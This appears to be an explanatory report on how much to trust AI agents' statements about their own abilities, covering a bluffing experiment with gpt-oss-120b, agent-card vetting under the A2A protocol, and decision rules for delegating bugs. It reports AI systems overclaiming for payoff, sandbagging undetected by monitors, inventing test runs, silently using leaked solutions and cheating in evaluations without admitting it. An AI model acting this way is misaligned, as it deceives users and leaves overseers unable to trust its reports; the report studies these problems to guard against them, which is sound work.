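In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent could then call a hard task easy, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

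Once the user does suspect it, the agent has a reputation to protect. If that reputation is good enough to survive a failure, the agent does best to call every hard task easy. If one failure would end the user's trust, it has to compare the fee now with the fee in the next round. Let δ be the weight it puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next. A bluff on a hard task gains the current fee for certain and loses the next one with probability .85, so bluffing every time pays if

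δ > .85 (1 − δ)

which means a δ above about .46. An agent that cares more about the future bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop completely, because the user would then forgive failures and bluffing would be free again.

An agent rarely benefits from under-reporting, or calling an easy task hard. It benefits only if the user treats a report of "hard" as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a report of "easy". Honest agents make that unlikely, because they report all their easy tasks as easy. The user must therefore believe that most agents are strategic, and even then the agent must also overclaim on some hard tasks. The game also assumes that the agent always wants the work, so it leaves out an obvious reason to under-report, which is to avoid a task.

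#### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they explained the rules, described the model as "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY," and told it to maximize its total payoff. They also gave it its true chance of success at the current task. The model had to calculate its payoff from each possible report before choosing one. They varied δ and the user's beliefs, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

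The model claimed an 85% chance of success on 98% of the easy tasks, but also on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The researchers had given it the correct figure, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the overclaiming. A high report was weak evidence of ability because it was only about 1.8 times as common for easy tasks as for hard ones. A low report was strong evidence that the model would probably fail, since it was about 26 times as common for hard tasks.

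The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the only equilibrium is to bluff every time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would believe it. It nearly always chose the report that it estimated would earn it more.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. The 56% comes from the version that produced the least bluffing, and the rate in four others was between 62% and 86%. Arghal and colleagues left out a sixth version, which gave the payoffs without describing what the user wanted. There, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, so it called easy tasks hard.

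#### Real questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. Arghal and colleagues asked it each multiple-choice mathematics question twice, once plainly and once as part of the game, and collected 1,088 valid pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
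| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but about two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher confidence, and the researchers couldn't establish why the answers got worse. The reports were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is more worrying for a user. In the game, more than half of the reports were exactly 100%, so a user can't use them to rank those answers.

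In the game, the model reported confidence of 60% or more on 65% of the questions for which its plain confidence was below 60%. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of that rise, since the researchers picked these questions for their low plain confidence.

#### What the game leaves out

The experiment shows what one fairly old model does when a prompt tells it to be strategic and it earns a fee for being chosen, not how often agents in ordinary use inflate their reports for gain. The user was simulated by a formula that always updated beliefs correctly, the model played only the first of the two rounds, and the fee didn't depend on success.

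Paying an agent only for success wouldn't remove its incentive to overstate its ability, since a 15% chance of a fee is still better than no fee. Penalizing failure could remove it. If the agent earned 10 cents for a success and lost 15 cents for a failure, it would break even at a 60% chance of success, the point at which the user should delegate, and would have no reason to seek tasks with lower odds. This works only if the agent responds to such payments.

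Arghal and colleagues also estimated that the measured bluffing would cause a user who took the reports at face value to lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs, she would recover less than a third of that loss. She couldn't recover the rest because she could no longer use the report to identify easy tasks. These figures assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, but nobody measured whether they do.

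### Where the distortion comes from

In the game, the agent inflates its reports because the prompt gives it a payoff to pursue. An agent can also inflate its reports because of how its developer trained it, and removing the payoff wouldn't fix that. Arghal and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback made models manipulative or flattering. A model that learned to sound confident because people rated confident answers highly would do so under any prompt. Models' tendency to describe themselves flatteringly may have a similar origin. The best check is to compare the model before and after that training, which outsiders can do only if the developer has released both versions.

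The prompt's wording can matter even when the payoffs stay the same, as the range from 56% to 86% shows. An engineer can test how sensitive her agent is to wording by asking the same question in several ways.

The provider may also gain from inflated reports, even if the model has no goals of its own. A company that charges for each task earns more when its agent sounds capable. It can exaggerate the agent's published list of skills, or add hidden instructions that tell the agent to be confident. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could use such hidden prompts to make reports less truthful. If the engineer can also reach the underlying model directly, she can give the same bugs to it and to the provider's product. A large difference in confidence without a matching difference in success rates would suggest that something the provider added is responsible.

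### Why a claim of inability is harder to check

A work sample is a good check on an overclaim because an agent that claims an ability has every reason to pass. If it says it can fix login bugs and then fails on 18 out of 20, an engineer can stop believing it. If an agent says it *can't* do something, passing would refute the claim, but the agent may have no reason to pass, so it could fail whether or not the claim is true.

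*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more formal version of the argument. Someone with normal color vision can pretend not to see the difference between red and green. Someone who is color-blind can't keep pretending to see it, because a tester will eventually show them two cards that look the same to them. In general, an agent that notices a distinction can answer as if it didn't, but one that misses it must treat both cases alike. Tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates.

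Mahran proves this for a simplified agent that has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same input. The proof is about noticing differences, which may be necessary for a task but isn't enough to complete it. It also assumes that the agent can work out how its tester sees things and imitate a weaker agent exactly. A better tester might detect an imperfect imitation. Even so, Mahran seems right to draw the practical conclusion that anyone who argues from a model's behavior alone that it lacks an ability is assuming that it tried.

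Whether an agent is unable or unwilling to fix her bug hardly matters to the engineer, because it is no use to her either way. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to leave out a safeguard because the model supposedly can't do the harm that the safeguard prevents.

AI models can deliberately perform below their ability. Mahran cites van der Weij and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that developers can train a model to score roughly as a weaker one would. If a model underperforms without saying so, anyone who sees only its scores will underestimate it. An open refusal would be less misleading, because researchers would know not to treat the results as a measure of ability.

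### A test for manipulability

An engineer can measure how much incentives change an agent's reports by keeping the tasks fixed and varying only what she tells the agent it will gain. Dunlop and colleagues did something similar with people, asking them to answer once honestly and once as applicants.

She starts with 100 old bugs and has the agent attempt them under a prompt that mentions no reward. These results serve as the criterion for every version of the test, so a reward can't change the reports and the quality of the work at the same time, as it did in the mathematics experiment. She then asks for forecasts in fresh sessions, using several prompts that differ in one sentence:

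- The sentence says something irrelevant, such as which office the team works in.
- The agent's provider earns a fee if she gives it the bug, whatever the result.
- The provider earns a fee only if the fix passes the hidden tests.
- The agent gets an easier bug if it turns this one down.

The prompt shouldn't call the agent strategic or hint that it may misreport, because the agent may follow the hint. Running the irrelevant version twice and comparing the results would also show how much the forecasts vary by chance.

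The comparison needs both the level of the forecasts and their discrimination. In an invented example, two agents each fix 40 of the same 100 bugs. When nobody mentions a reward, they make identical forecasts, giving an 80% chance of success to 32 of the bugs they fix and 12 of those they don't, and 50% to the rest. When promised a fee for being chosen, agent C adds 15 percentage points to every forecast. Agent D still uses only 80% and 50%, but now gives 80% to all 40 of the bugs it fixes and 54 of the 60 it doesn't.

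| | Average forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent, no reward mentioned | 63% | .80 |
| Agent C, promised a fee | 78% | .80 |
| Agent D, promised a fee | 78% | .55 |

The average forecast rises by the same amount for both agents. The engineer can correct Agent C's forecasts by subtracting 15 points, as long as the incentive stays the same. No correction will help much with Agent D, because it now gives nearly every bug the same forecast. With 100 bugs, a drop in AUROC as large as Agent D's would be clear, but a drop of .05 could easily be chance.

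Only the version that rewards turning work down gives the agent a reason to understate its ability. If the agent's forecasts of its own success fall in that version and rise when it earns a fee for being chosen, it is responding to its incentives. If its forecasts rise in both versions, the mention of any reward may simply make it sound more confident.

An agent that passes this test may still overstate its abilities, since a habit it acquired in training would affect all the versions equally. It may also not believe it will get the promised reward, or may realize it is being tested. So a change in the reports is good evidence that incentives can affect them, but a lack of change is weaker evidence that they can't.

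#### Adding invented skills

The engineer can add bait to each version with little extra work. When she asks for the forecasts, she also asks the agent how familiar it is with 25 programming tools, eight of which she has made up, the same proportions as in a short over-claiming questionnaire that Bing and Davison describe. She should search for each invented name first, as Levashina and colleagues did, because a plausible name may belong to something real.

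Questions about invented tools should cover the agent's experience or knowledge, not whether it could use them, because an agent that can read documentation might reasonably say it could use almost anything. Names and details should be specific, since a vague description can lead to an honest mistake. Asking for an explanation also helps. Of 50 candidates who said they often used an invented budgeting technique, 44% left the explanation blank.

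A language model is more likely than a person to make up an answer about something that doesn't exist. Mason and Anand found that models could be most confident when they did this, so an agent may claim it can use an invented tool even when it has nothing to gain. The engineer should therefore compare the number of false claims with and without a reward. If the agent claims two of the eight invented tools when no reward is mentioned and six when it expects a fee, two of the six claims are probably ordinary fabrication, and the other four are more likely due to the fee.

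## How to vet the abilities that agents advertise to one another

When an agent delegates work to another company's agent, the first claim of ability it sees is usually a listing written by that company. The company has a reason to exaggerate, since it earns a fee when its agent is chosen. The caller (the agent that wants help, or the people who run it) has to judge the listing before seeing any work.

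### What an agent card contains

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for delegating tasks between agents. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). A company that offers an agent publishes a machine-readable file, called an agent card, at a fixed address on its website. A caller can fetch the card from that address, find it through a registry, or use an address that its developers entered beforehand.

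The table goes through the sample card in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which describes an invented route-planning agent.

| Field | Entry on the sample card | What a caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "GeoSpatial Route Planner Agent" and two sentences about routes, traffic and maps | What the agent is for |
| Supported interfaces | Three web addresses, each with a message format | Where and how to send a task |
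| Provider | Example Geo Services Inc. | Which company claims to run it |
| Version | 1.2.0 | Which release this is |
| Capabilities | Live updates, notifications, a longer card for logged-in callers | Which communication features work |
| Security schemes | Google login | How to get access |
| Input and output modes | Structured data, plain text, images | Which file formats it handles |
| Skills | A route optimizer and a map generator | What it supposedly can do |
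| Signatures | One digital signature | Who signed the card |

The card's entry for the route optimizer contains a name, a sentence saying that it finds the best driving route in current traffic, some keywords, and two sample requests. The card doesn't state how often the routes are right. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the current version, describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at." It lists every standard field a card can have, and none is for a success rate or a test result.

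A provider could still write "94% accurate" in the description or put a figure in an extension, the protocol's slot for extra information. But the protocol doesn't require evidence for the figure, and callers that don't recognize the extension will probably ignore it.

The protocol also doesn't define what any skill means. Ghumare notes that a caller therefore needs a language model, or routing rules of its own, to match tasks to agents. A model that chooses by reading descriptions may well favor the agent with the best-written one.

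### What a signature proves

A provider can sign its card, though the protocol doesn't require it. The provider's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and uses a secret key to compute a signature from that text. The caller puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one word of a skill description since the provider signed the card.

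A valid signature therefore shows that whoever holds the secret key approved exactly this text. If the caller has good reason to believe the key belongs to Example Geo Services, the caller can tell who published the card. But neither signing the card nor checking the signature involves running the agent, so the signature is just as valid if the company signs a card for a route optimizer that gets half its routes wrong. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) makes the same point about correctly signed cards with deceptive claims.

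Signatures are still worth requiring, because they tie a claim to a company. If a caller later finds the claim false, it knows to doubt that company's other claims.

### Why good and bad providers look alike

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof argued that when only sellers know which used cars are "lemons" with hidden faults, buyers won't pay more than an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the average gets worse. Mittal argues that the same thing will happen to agents that advertise skills nobody can verify.

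Suppose that reliable agents do a task correctly 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, and that all of them publish the same listing. If λ is the share of reliable agents, the success rate a caller should expect from any of them is

expected rate = λ × .92 + (1 − λ) × .55

If half of the agents succeed 55% of the time and the other half 92%, customers who can't tell them apart will expect a success rate of about 74% from any agent. A provider that spends money to raise its agent from 55% to 92% therefore earns nothing from the improvement. As providers stop paying for reliability, the expected rate falls toward 55%. Reliable providers may also leave the open market if they can earn more elsewhere, for example from customers who already know them.

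A reliable provider can't set itself apart by publishing a more impressive listing, because unreliable providers could easily copy any wording that earned more trust.

Mittal's paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. It includes a simulation in which the market collapses as predicted, but the simulation uses no language models, and the 92% and 55% figures are invented. The proof also assumes that callers have no information except the listings. Real callers know some companies by name and remember which agents failed them, so a real market would probably decline less.

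The public market is also still tiny. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 agent cards. There may be many more inside companies, where callers have other ways to learn how good an agent is.

### How errors build up along a chain

An unreliable agent can do more damage when agents delegate to one another in a chain. In Mittal's example, a planning agent asks agent A to extract the obligations from a contract, A asks B to summarize the clauses, and B asks C to work out the cross-references. If each of the three is right 85% of the time, the chance that all three are right is

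.85 × .85 × .85 = .61

so the planning agent gets a correct result only about 61% of the time, even though each agent on its own looks fairly dependable.

This calculation assumes that the agents' failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure makes the others no more or less likely to fail. The chain would be right 85% of the time if all three failed on exactly the same contracts, and only 55% of the time if they never failed on the same contract. Agents built on similar models tend to find the same tasks hard, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 61%. But when two agents share weaknesses, one asked to check the other's work is likely to miss its mistakes.

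The calculation also assumes that any error spoils the final result and that nobody corrects errors along the way. If a check after each step caught half the errors and someone fixed them, each step would be right 92.5% of the time and the whole chain about 79%.

### Whether agents choose partners on unsupported claims

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested what happens when software sends each task to the agent that claims the highest quality. In a simulation with ten agents, three exaggerated enough to make the highest claims. Choosing by claimed quality gave an average quality of .55, compared with .68 for choosing at random and .95 for choosing by true quality.

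The simulated result follows almost directly from the setup, since the software was bound to choose an exaggerator every time. When Prakash varied how many agents exaggerated and by how much, choosing by claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 versions. It did better in some of the others, where exaggeration was rarer or milder.

Prakash also ran a test with real models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that could answer in only one or two sentences. Prakash gave the restricted Haiku the highest claimed score, so the software always chose it. Its answers to ten reasoning tasks averaged 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 when the software chose among the three models at random. Always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also averaged 9.30, so choosing by verified scores did no better than choosing at random. Ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from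 such small differences, and Sonnet judged all the answers, including its own.

Prakash assigned the false claims in both experiments and used a fixed rule to choose among the agents. The experiments therefore show the harm a bad rule can cause, but not how often agents follow one.

In Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), language models acting for customers looked for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and negotiated with the businesses' agents. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Favoring the first proposal isn't the same as believing a false claim, and the models are now old. But better evidence about providers won't help an agent that accepts the first offer, so a team should check that its agent compares several.

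A team also can't learn how its agent chooses partners just by asking it. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues in which how much models said they trusted one another was only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to how they behaved.

### What registries check

A registry could spare callers much of this work by testing agents before listing them. Most of the existing ones check something easier.

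A2A Registry, a public directory, checks every 30 minutes that each listed agent is working and records whether its card follows the standard format. The registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, verifies that publishers control the account or domain they use, according to Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents*.

The catalog APIs.io grades cards on their structure. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports that 65 of the 20,185 websites that responded had a card, and that only 10 of those cards passed every check. The count of 10 is doubtful, because Lane marks cards down for using a field name that is correct in version 1.0 of A2A. Even a perfect grade would mean only that other programs can read the card.

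In *TessIndex*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) reviewed existing registries and found that claims of ability were often self-declared, weakly verified or unconnected to any record of work. ERC-8004, a proposed blockchain standard, partly addresses these problems with separate registries for feedback and for validation results. Goenka and colleagues propose a registry that would test each claim and store proof of the result.

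*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents present a signed credential for each skill, so that a caller could check who issued it, which agent it belongs to and whether it is still current. But the company that distributes the skill would issue the credential, so it would show only that the agent has the skill's software or instructions, not how well the agent uses them. Zou and colleagues have not yet published performance tests of their design.

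For now, a registry listing may be good evidence that an agent exists, responds and belongs to a particular company, but callers have to find out for themselves how well the agent works.

### How to vet an advertised skill

Mittal's remedies come from economists' work on markets with hidden quality. They amount to five steps that a team can build into the software that chooses agents.

#### Ask for a claim that someone could check

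A useful claim includes a success rate, the test set behind it, the date of the test, the version of the agent and an expiry date. In an adaptation of Mittal's example, a provider might state that version 3.2 of its agent correctly summarized 182 of 200 indemnification clauses (91%) from a named test set in October 2026. The provider might add that the agent does worse on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens and that the claim expires after thirty days.

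The claim should include the number of test cases. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 86% to 94% with 182 right out of 200, but about 70% to 97% with 18 right out of 20.

The claim should also include who measured the rate. Prakash proposes labels that show whether a figure was reported by the provider, observed by the caller's system, vouched for by a third party, or taken from an outside benchmark. The caller's software can then ignore unsupported figures or give them less weight.

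#### Send tasks with known answers

Before handing over the real contract, the caller can send the agent a few clauses that a lawyer has already summarized and compare the agent's summaries with the lawyer's. The test requests should look ordinary so that the agent doesn't treat them differently, and, like any work sample, they should closely resemble the real work.

Mittal estimates that testing takes at most one extra call for each new pairing of agent and task. That is too optimistic, because an agent that is right 55% of the time will pass a single test more often than not. If the caller sends ten tasks and requires at least eight correct answers, an agent that is right 92% of the time will pass in about 96% of cases, and the 55% agent in about 10%. Passing the ten-task test therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 10, compared with 1.7 for passing a single task.

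#### Ask for a third-party result that others can reproduce

Testing every new agent on ten tasks can be expensive, so callers may want to share the cost by using an attester, an independent party that tests an agent once and signs the result for everyone to use. Mittal recommends that the attester publish the test, the settings and a full record of the agent's answers, so that callers can repeat part of the test instead of trusting the attester.

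Scores from identical runs of the same agent can differ by a few percentage points. If an agent advertises a score of 91%, getting 88% on a repeat is therefore not a sign of fraud, but getting 60% is if the test is large.

#### Keep a record of outcomes

Once the agent is doing real work, the caller can record how each task turned out. The caller should base this record on checks of the finished work and organize it by kind of task, since an agent that summarizes clauses well may be poor at cross-references.

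*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that success with guidance is weak evidence that an agent can work alone, so the record should show when the agent had help. A caller that takes over a task early can't see what the agent could have done. A caller that responds to one failure by checking everything loses most of the benefit of delegating.

Callers can pool their records to build a reputation for each agent. New callers can start from that reputation, but they then depend on other callers' honesty.

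#### Test again when the model changes

The provider fills in the card's version field, and the protocol doesn't force the provider to update it, so the version may stay the same when the model changes. A caller that keeps a saved copy of the card, as the protocol recommends, may not see any change. Mittal proposes that old evidence expire whenever the version changes. To catch unannounced changes, the caller can keep mixing a few tasks with known answers into the regular work.

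### When honesty pays

Under Mittal's condition for honest advertising, keeping up a false claim must cost a provider more than the claim brings in. That cost includes passing the tests and losing business when callers discover the truth. Proving a true claim must also be cheap enough that honest providers will do it.

Suppose a false claim earns a provider an extra $10 per job, and being caught costs it $200 in future work. Exaggerating then loses money if the chance of being caught on each job is above 5%. A caller can exceed that by carefully checking one job in ten, provided the check exposes the false claim more than half the time.

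This gives an incentive only to providers that know they are exaggerating. Many may believe their overstated claims, especially if they rely on what the agent reports about itself. Testing will still expose those claims, so providers that don't want to lose business have a reason to test their agents before advertising them.

A provider that can cheaply start again under a new name has much less to lose. If a new identity costs $20 and callers treat newcomers like everyone else, the chance of being caught would have to be above 50% to deter the same exaggeration. Callers can give new agents only small or low-risk jobs, or ask for a deposit that the provider loses if its claim proves false. Both measures make it harder for honest newcomers to compete with established agents.

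An attester may take money from the providers it tests. Publishing full records makes invented results easier to catch, but an attester can still favor a client by choosing tests that suit the client's agent. The caller's best protection is its own records of how agents perform. If an attester certifies a rate of 91% and the agent then gets 22 of 40 clauses right, the caller should put less trust in that attester's other certificates. The fraud can still be profitable until callers have seen enough results to notice.

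Known-answer tasks can leak, so they need to be replaced regularly. Keeping tasks secret is harder for attesters, because publishing a test lets others repeat it but also lets providers train on it. One compromise is to keep the tasks secret until the test is over, then publish them and use new ones next time.

All five steps work only if someone can tell good work from bad at a reasonable cost. When an agent advises on whether to settle a lawsuit, for example, it may take years to find out whether the advice was right, and Mittal accepts that the lemons problem may have no solution in such cases.

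## How much weight to give a self-report in a decision

Once the engineer has tested her agent's forecasts on 100 old bugs, she can use the results when a new bug comes in. In that test the agent fixed 32 bugs, and a forecast of 90% had a likelihood ratio of about 1.42. Before she asks for a forecast, the odds that the agent will fix the new bug are 32 to 68. If it forecasts 90%, she multiplies the odds by 1.42 and gets a 40% chance of a fix. If it forecasts 60%, the ratio is about 0.53 and the chance falls to 20%.

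She can also use these ratios where the base rate is different. If the agent fixes 70% of the bugs in a simpler service, a forecast of 90% raises the chance of a fix there to 77%, and a forecast of 60% lowers it to 55%. This assumes that the forecasts separate successes from failures equally well in both services, which she can confirm only by testing the agent in the simpler one.

Asking the agent again adds little evidence. If it repeats its 90%, she shouldn't multiply by 1.42 a second time, because the second answer comes from the same model reading the same description.

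### When a report changes the decision

To decide whether to delegate the bug, she also needs to know what each outcome is worth. Let r be the value of a fixed bug, e the cost of fixing it herself and c the agent's fee. Fixing it herself leaves her with r − e. Delegating leaves her with pr − c on average, where p is the agent's chance of success. Delegating is better when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r

The 60% threshold in *The Confidence Game* comes from the same rule.

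Suppose a fix is worth $10 to a developer, the agent charges $2 per attempt, and fixing the bug herself takes $6 of her time. She should delegate only if the agent has more than a 60% chance of fixing the bug. Even when the agent forecasts 90%, its actual chance is only 40%, so she should do the work herself whatever it forecasts. If she took the 90% at face value and delegated, she would gain an average of $2 per bug instead of the $4 she would gain by doing the work herself.

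If the bug would take $8.50 of her time, the threshold drops to 35%, and she should delegate the bug after a forecast of 90% but keep it after a forecast of 60%. With no forecast, she would put the agent's chance of success at 32% and fix every bug herself, gaining $1.50 per bug. Delegating the bugs with high forecasts gains her an average of $2 each, 50 cents more than fixing them herself. Six bugs in ten get a high forecast, so the reports are worth an average of 30 cents per bug. Perfect forecasts would be worth $2.08 per bug.

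The 30-cent gain doesn't include the cost of asking. Kaddour and colleagues paid 23 cents for an ordinary forecast about a finished patch, which would use up most of the gain. If the bugs were worth a hundred times as much, that cost would hardly matter.

The threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. If a bad patch does damage worth h, r + h replaces r in the rule. If tests catch every bad patch and she then fixes the bug herself, she should delegate whenever p is above c/e.

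| Her own cost and what follows a failure | Chance needed to delegate | After "90%" | After "60%" | Value of the reports per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, bug stays unfixed | 60% | Does it herself | Does it herself | $0 |
| $8.50, bug stays unfixed | 35% | Delegates | Does it herself | $0.30 |
| $8.50, bug stays unfixed and the patch does $10 of damage | 68% | Does it herself | Does it herself | $0 |
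| $6, tests catch the failure and she fixes the bug | 33% | Delegates | Does it herself | $0.24 |
| $8.50, tests catch the failure and she fixes the bug | 24% | Delegates | Does it herself | $0.12 |

The reports have value only when the threshold lies between 20% and 40%, the two estimates they can lead to. They are worth most, 48 cents per bug, when the threshold equals the base rate of 32%, because she would otherwise be most undecided there. A weak self-report can also become useful when tests catch bad patches, which is why it changes her decision in the fourth row but not in the first.

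These thresholds are more exact than the estimates she compares them with. The 40% comes from 60 bugs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 53%, which includes the 35% threshold. For one ten-dollar bug, she can go with her best estimate. If she will use the same rule to assign thousands of bugs, she should test more of them first.

### What a report adds to a test

She may have better evidence than the agent's word. Suppose she has also sorted her old bugs by kind and recorded how often the agent fixes each kind. This works like a work sample, because she can use the success rate for a kind to predict the result on a new bug of that kind. The question is then whether the self-report has incremental validity. If r₁ is the validity of the work sample, r₂ that of the self-report and r₁₂ the correlation between them, their best combination has a validity of R, where

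R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The self-report in the 100-bug test had a validity of .21. Suppose the work sample has a validity of .50 and the two correlate at .30. Their combined validity is then about .504, so the self-report adds almost nothing. If they were uncorrelated, the combined validity would be .54. If they correlated at .42, the self-report would add nothing, because it would only repeat information she already had from the work sample. A forecast that mainly reflects how hard a task is for any AI system probably overlaps a good deal with her records, since those show which kinds of bug are hard.

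A self-report helps more when the test is poor. If a work sample has a validity of .20 and its correlation with the self-report is still .30, the two together have a validity of .25.

The two measures also have to be weighted correctly. In the first example, the best formula weights the work sample about seven times as heavily as the self-report. If she averaged the two equally on a common scale, the validity would fall from .50 to .44. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found something similar when they combined seven self-ratings from each model, including ones with little predictive value, such as how pleasant a task was. Averaging the ratings equally lowered the AUROC by .07 to .12 compared with using confidence alone, depending on the group of models and tasks. A method that learned from past results how to combine the ratings raised it by .05 to .17.

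### Which decisions a self-report can support

Self-reports are most useful where a mistake does little harm and somebody soon notices it. One example is choosing whether to send a query to a small model or a large one. If the small model wrongly reports that it can't answer, the user pays for the larger model, and if it wrongly reports that it can, the user gets a bad answer and asks again. An agent that stops to ask for help is similar, since an unnecessary question takes a minute of somebody's time.

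The engineer can also use forecasts to choose what to test first. Tests are most valuable for the kinds of bug where her estimate is close to the threshold, because those results are most likely to change what she does. A misleading forecast then only wastes some of her time, as long as she eventually tests the other kinds too.

A self-report should never be the only reason for delegating something consequential. Suppose a bad patch to the login service would lock out customers and do $1,000 of damage. With her own cost at $8.50, the success probability she needs before delegating rises to 99.4%. Starting from a base rate of 32%, she would need a report with a likelihood ratio of about 330, and her agent's is 1.42. A ratio that high would also be hard to confirm. Even if the agent made the report before every success, she would have to see about a thousand failures, none preceded by the report,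 to be 95% sure the ratio was high enough.

Testing the agent on twenty old bugs can't establish a 99.4% success rate either. It is usually easier to reduce the damage a bad patch could do, for instance by having a colleague review the patch and releasing it to a few users first.

Her measured ratio also applies only to work like the work she tested. Results from login bugs can't support a decision about payment bugs, however good they are. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI systems used in hiring, describes the same principle as a "claim ceiling" for each kind of evidence, above which a broader claim needs new evidence.

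Nobody should treat a model's statement that it lacks a dangerous ability as proof of the lack, since the model may have no reason to pass a test that would refute the statement. To find the likelihood ratio of "I can't do this", an evaluator would also have to count how often models say it when they can, which requires other evidence of which models can. A model's statement that it has a dangerous ability is more useful, because it is a reason to test for that ability sooner.

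### How developers and official evaluators treat models' statements

Developers judge ability mainly by tests and use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Under its safety framework, Anthropic assessed whether the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. It concluded that the model couldn't, and the most important evidence was its staff's heavy use of the model in their daily work. Anthropic also used an internal test that gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has it diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. METR had ten business days to test the model and also drew on the model's benchmark scores, a questionnaire completed by Anthropic and an interview with an Anthropic staff member.

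Anthropic's staff also found that the model often states guesses as facts and "exaggerates the completeness of its work." In one session, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It couldn't run code, but it reported that the new opponent had won decisively "in my runs." When Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activations at that point into words, the translation described the runs as invented. If the translation is right, the model had the information it needed to report truthfully and didn't use it.

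Even a true report of success can mislead people about an agent's ability. Anthropic gave the model coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, and it used a leaked solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. An engineer who saw only the working code would credit the agent with more skill than it had shown.

Asking staff instead of the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because people also overrate the help they get. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, which METR suspects was too high. Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own didn't hold up either, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

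Anthropic interviews its models at length about their welfare rather than their abilities. Even on welfare, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check the model's self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

Developers testing for a dangerous ability also have to consider whether the model is hiding it. Anthropic had a grader model look for deliberate underperformance in 800 transcripts from tests of biological, chemical and cyber abilities, and the grader found no real signs of it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors noticing when it was pushed to do so. That is a reason not to rely too much on such checks. It doesn't show that any model underperforms unprompted, and the two companies used different models and monitors. Still, it means that a low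 score and a clean transcript can't prove that an ability is absent.

Official evaluators worry about the same error. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires tests that minimize deception by the model and under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out everything the model can do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). To reduce under-elicitation, testers can, for example, give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist for its own testers that covers fixing obvious failures, giving models suitable tools and trying every useful prompting technique.

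In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI also tested self-reports directly, using tasks where models had to hack into a simulated system within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. When researchers asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI concluded that asking a model isn't a reliable way to detect cheating, and it has people review transcripts before it publishes results.

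*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that consistent practices for making AI tests valid are only beginning to emerge. A second NIST draft, described by ANSI (2026), offers organizations a four-stage method for building their own tests, including tests of agents. A company that wants to check its agents' self-reports therefore still has to work out much of the procedure itself.

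### The case for using self-reports more

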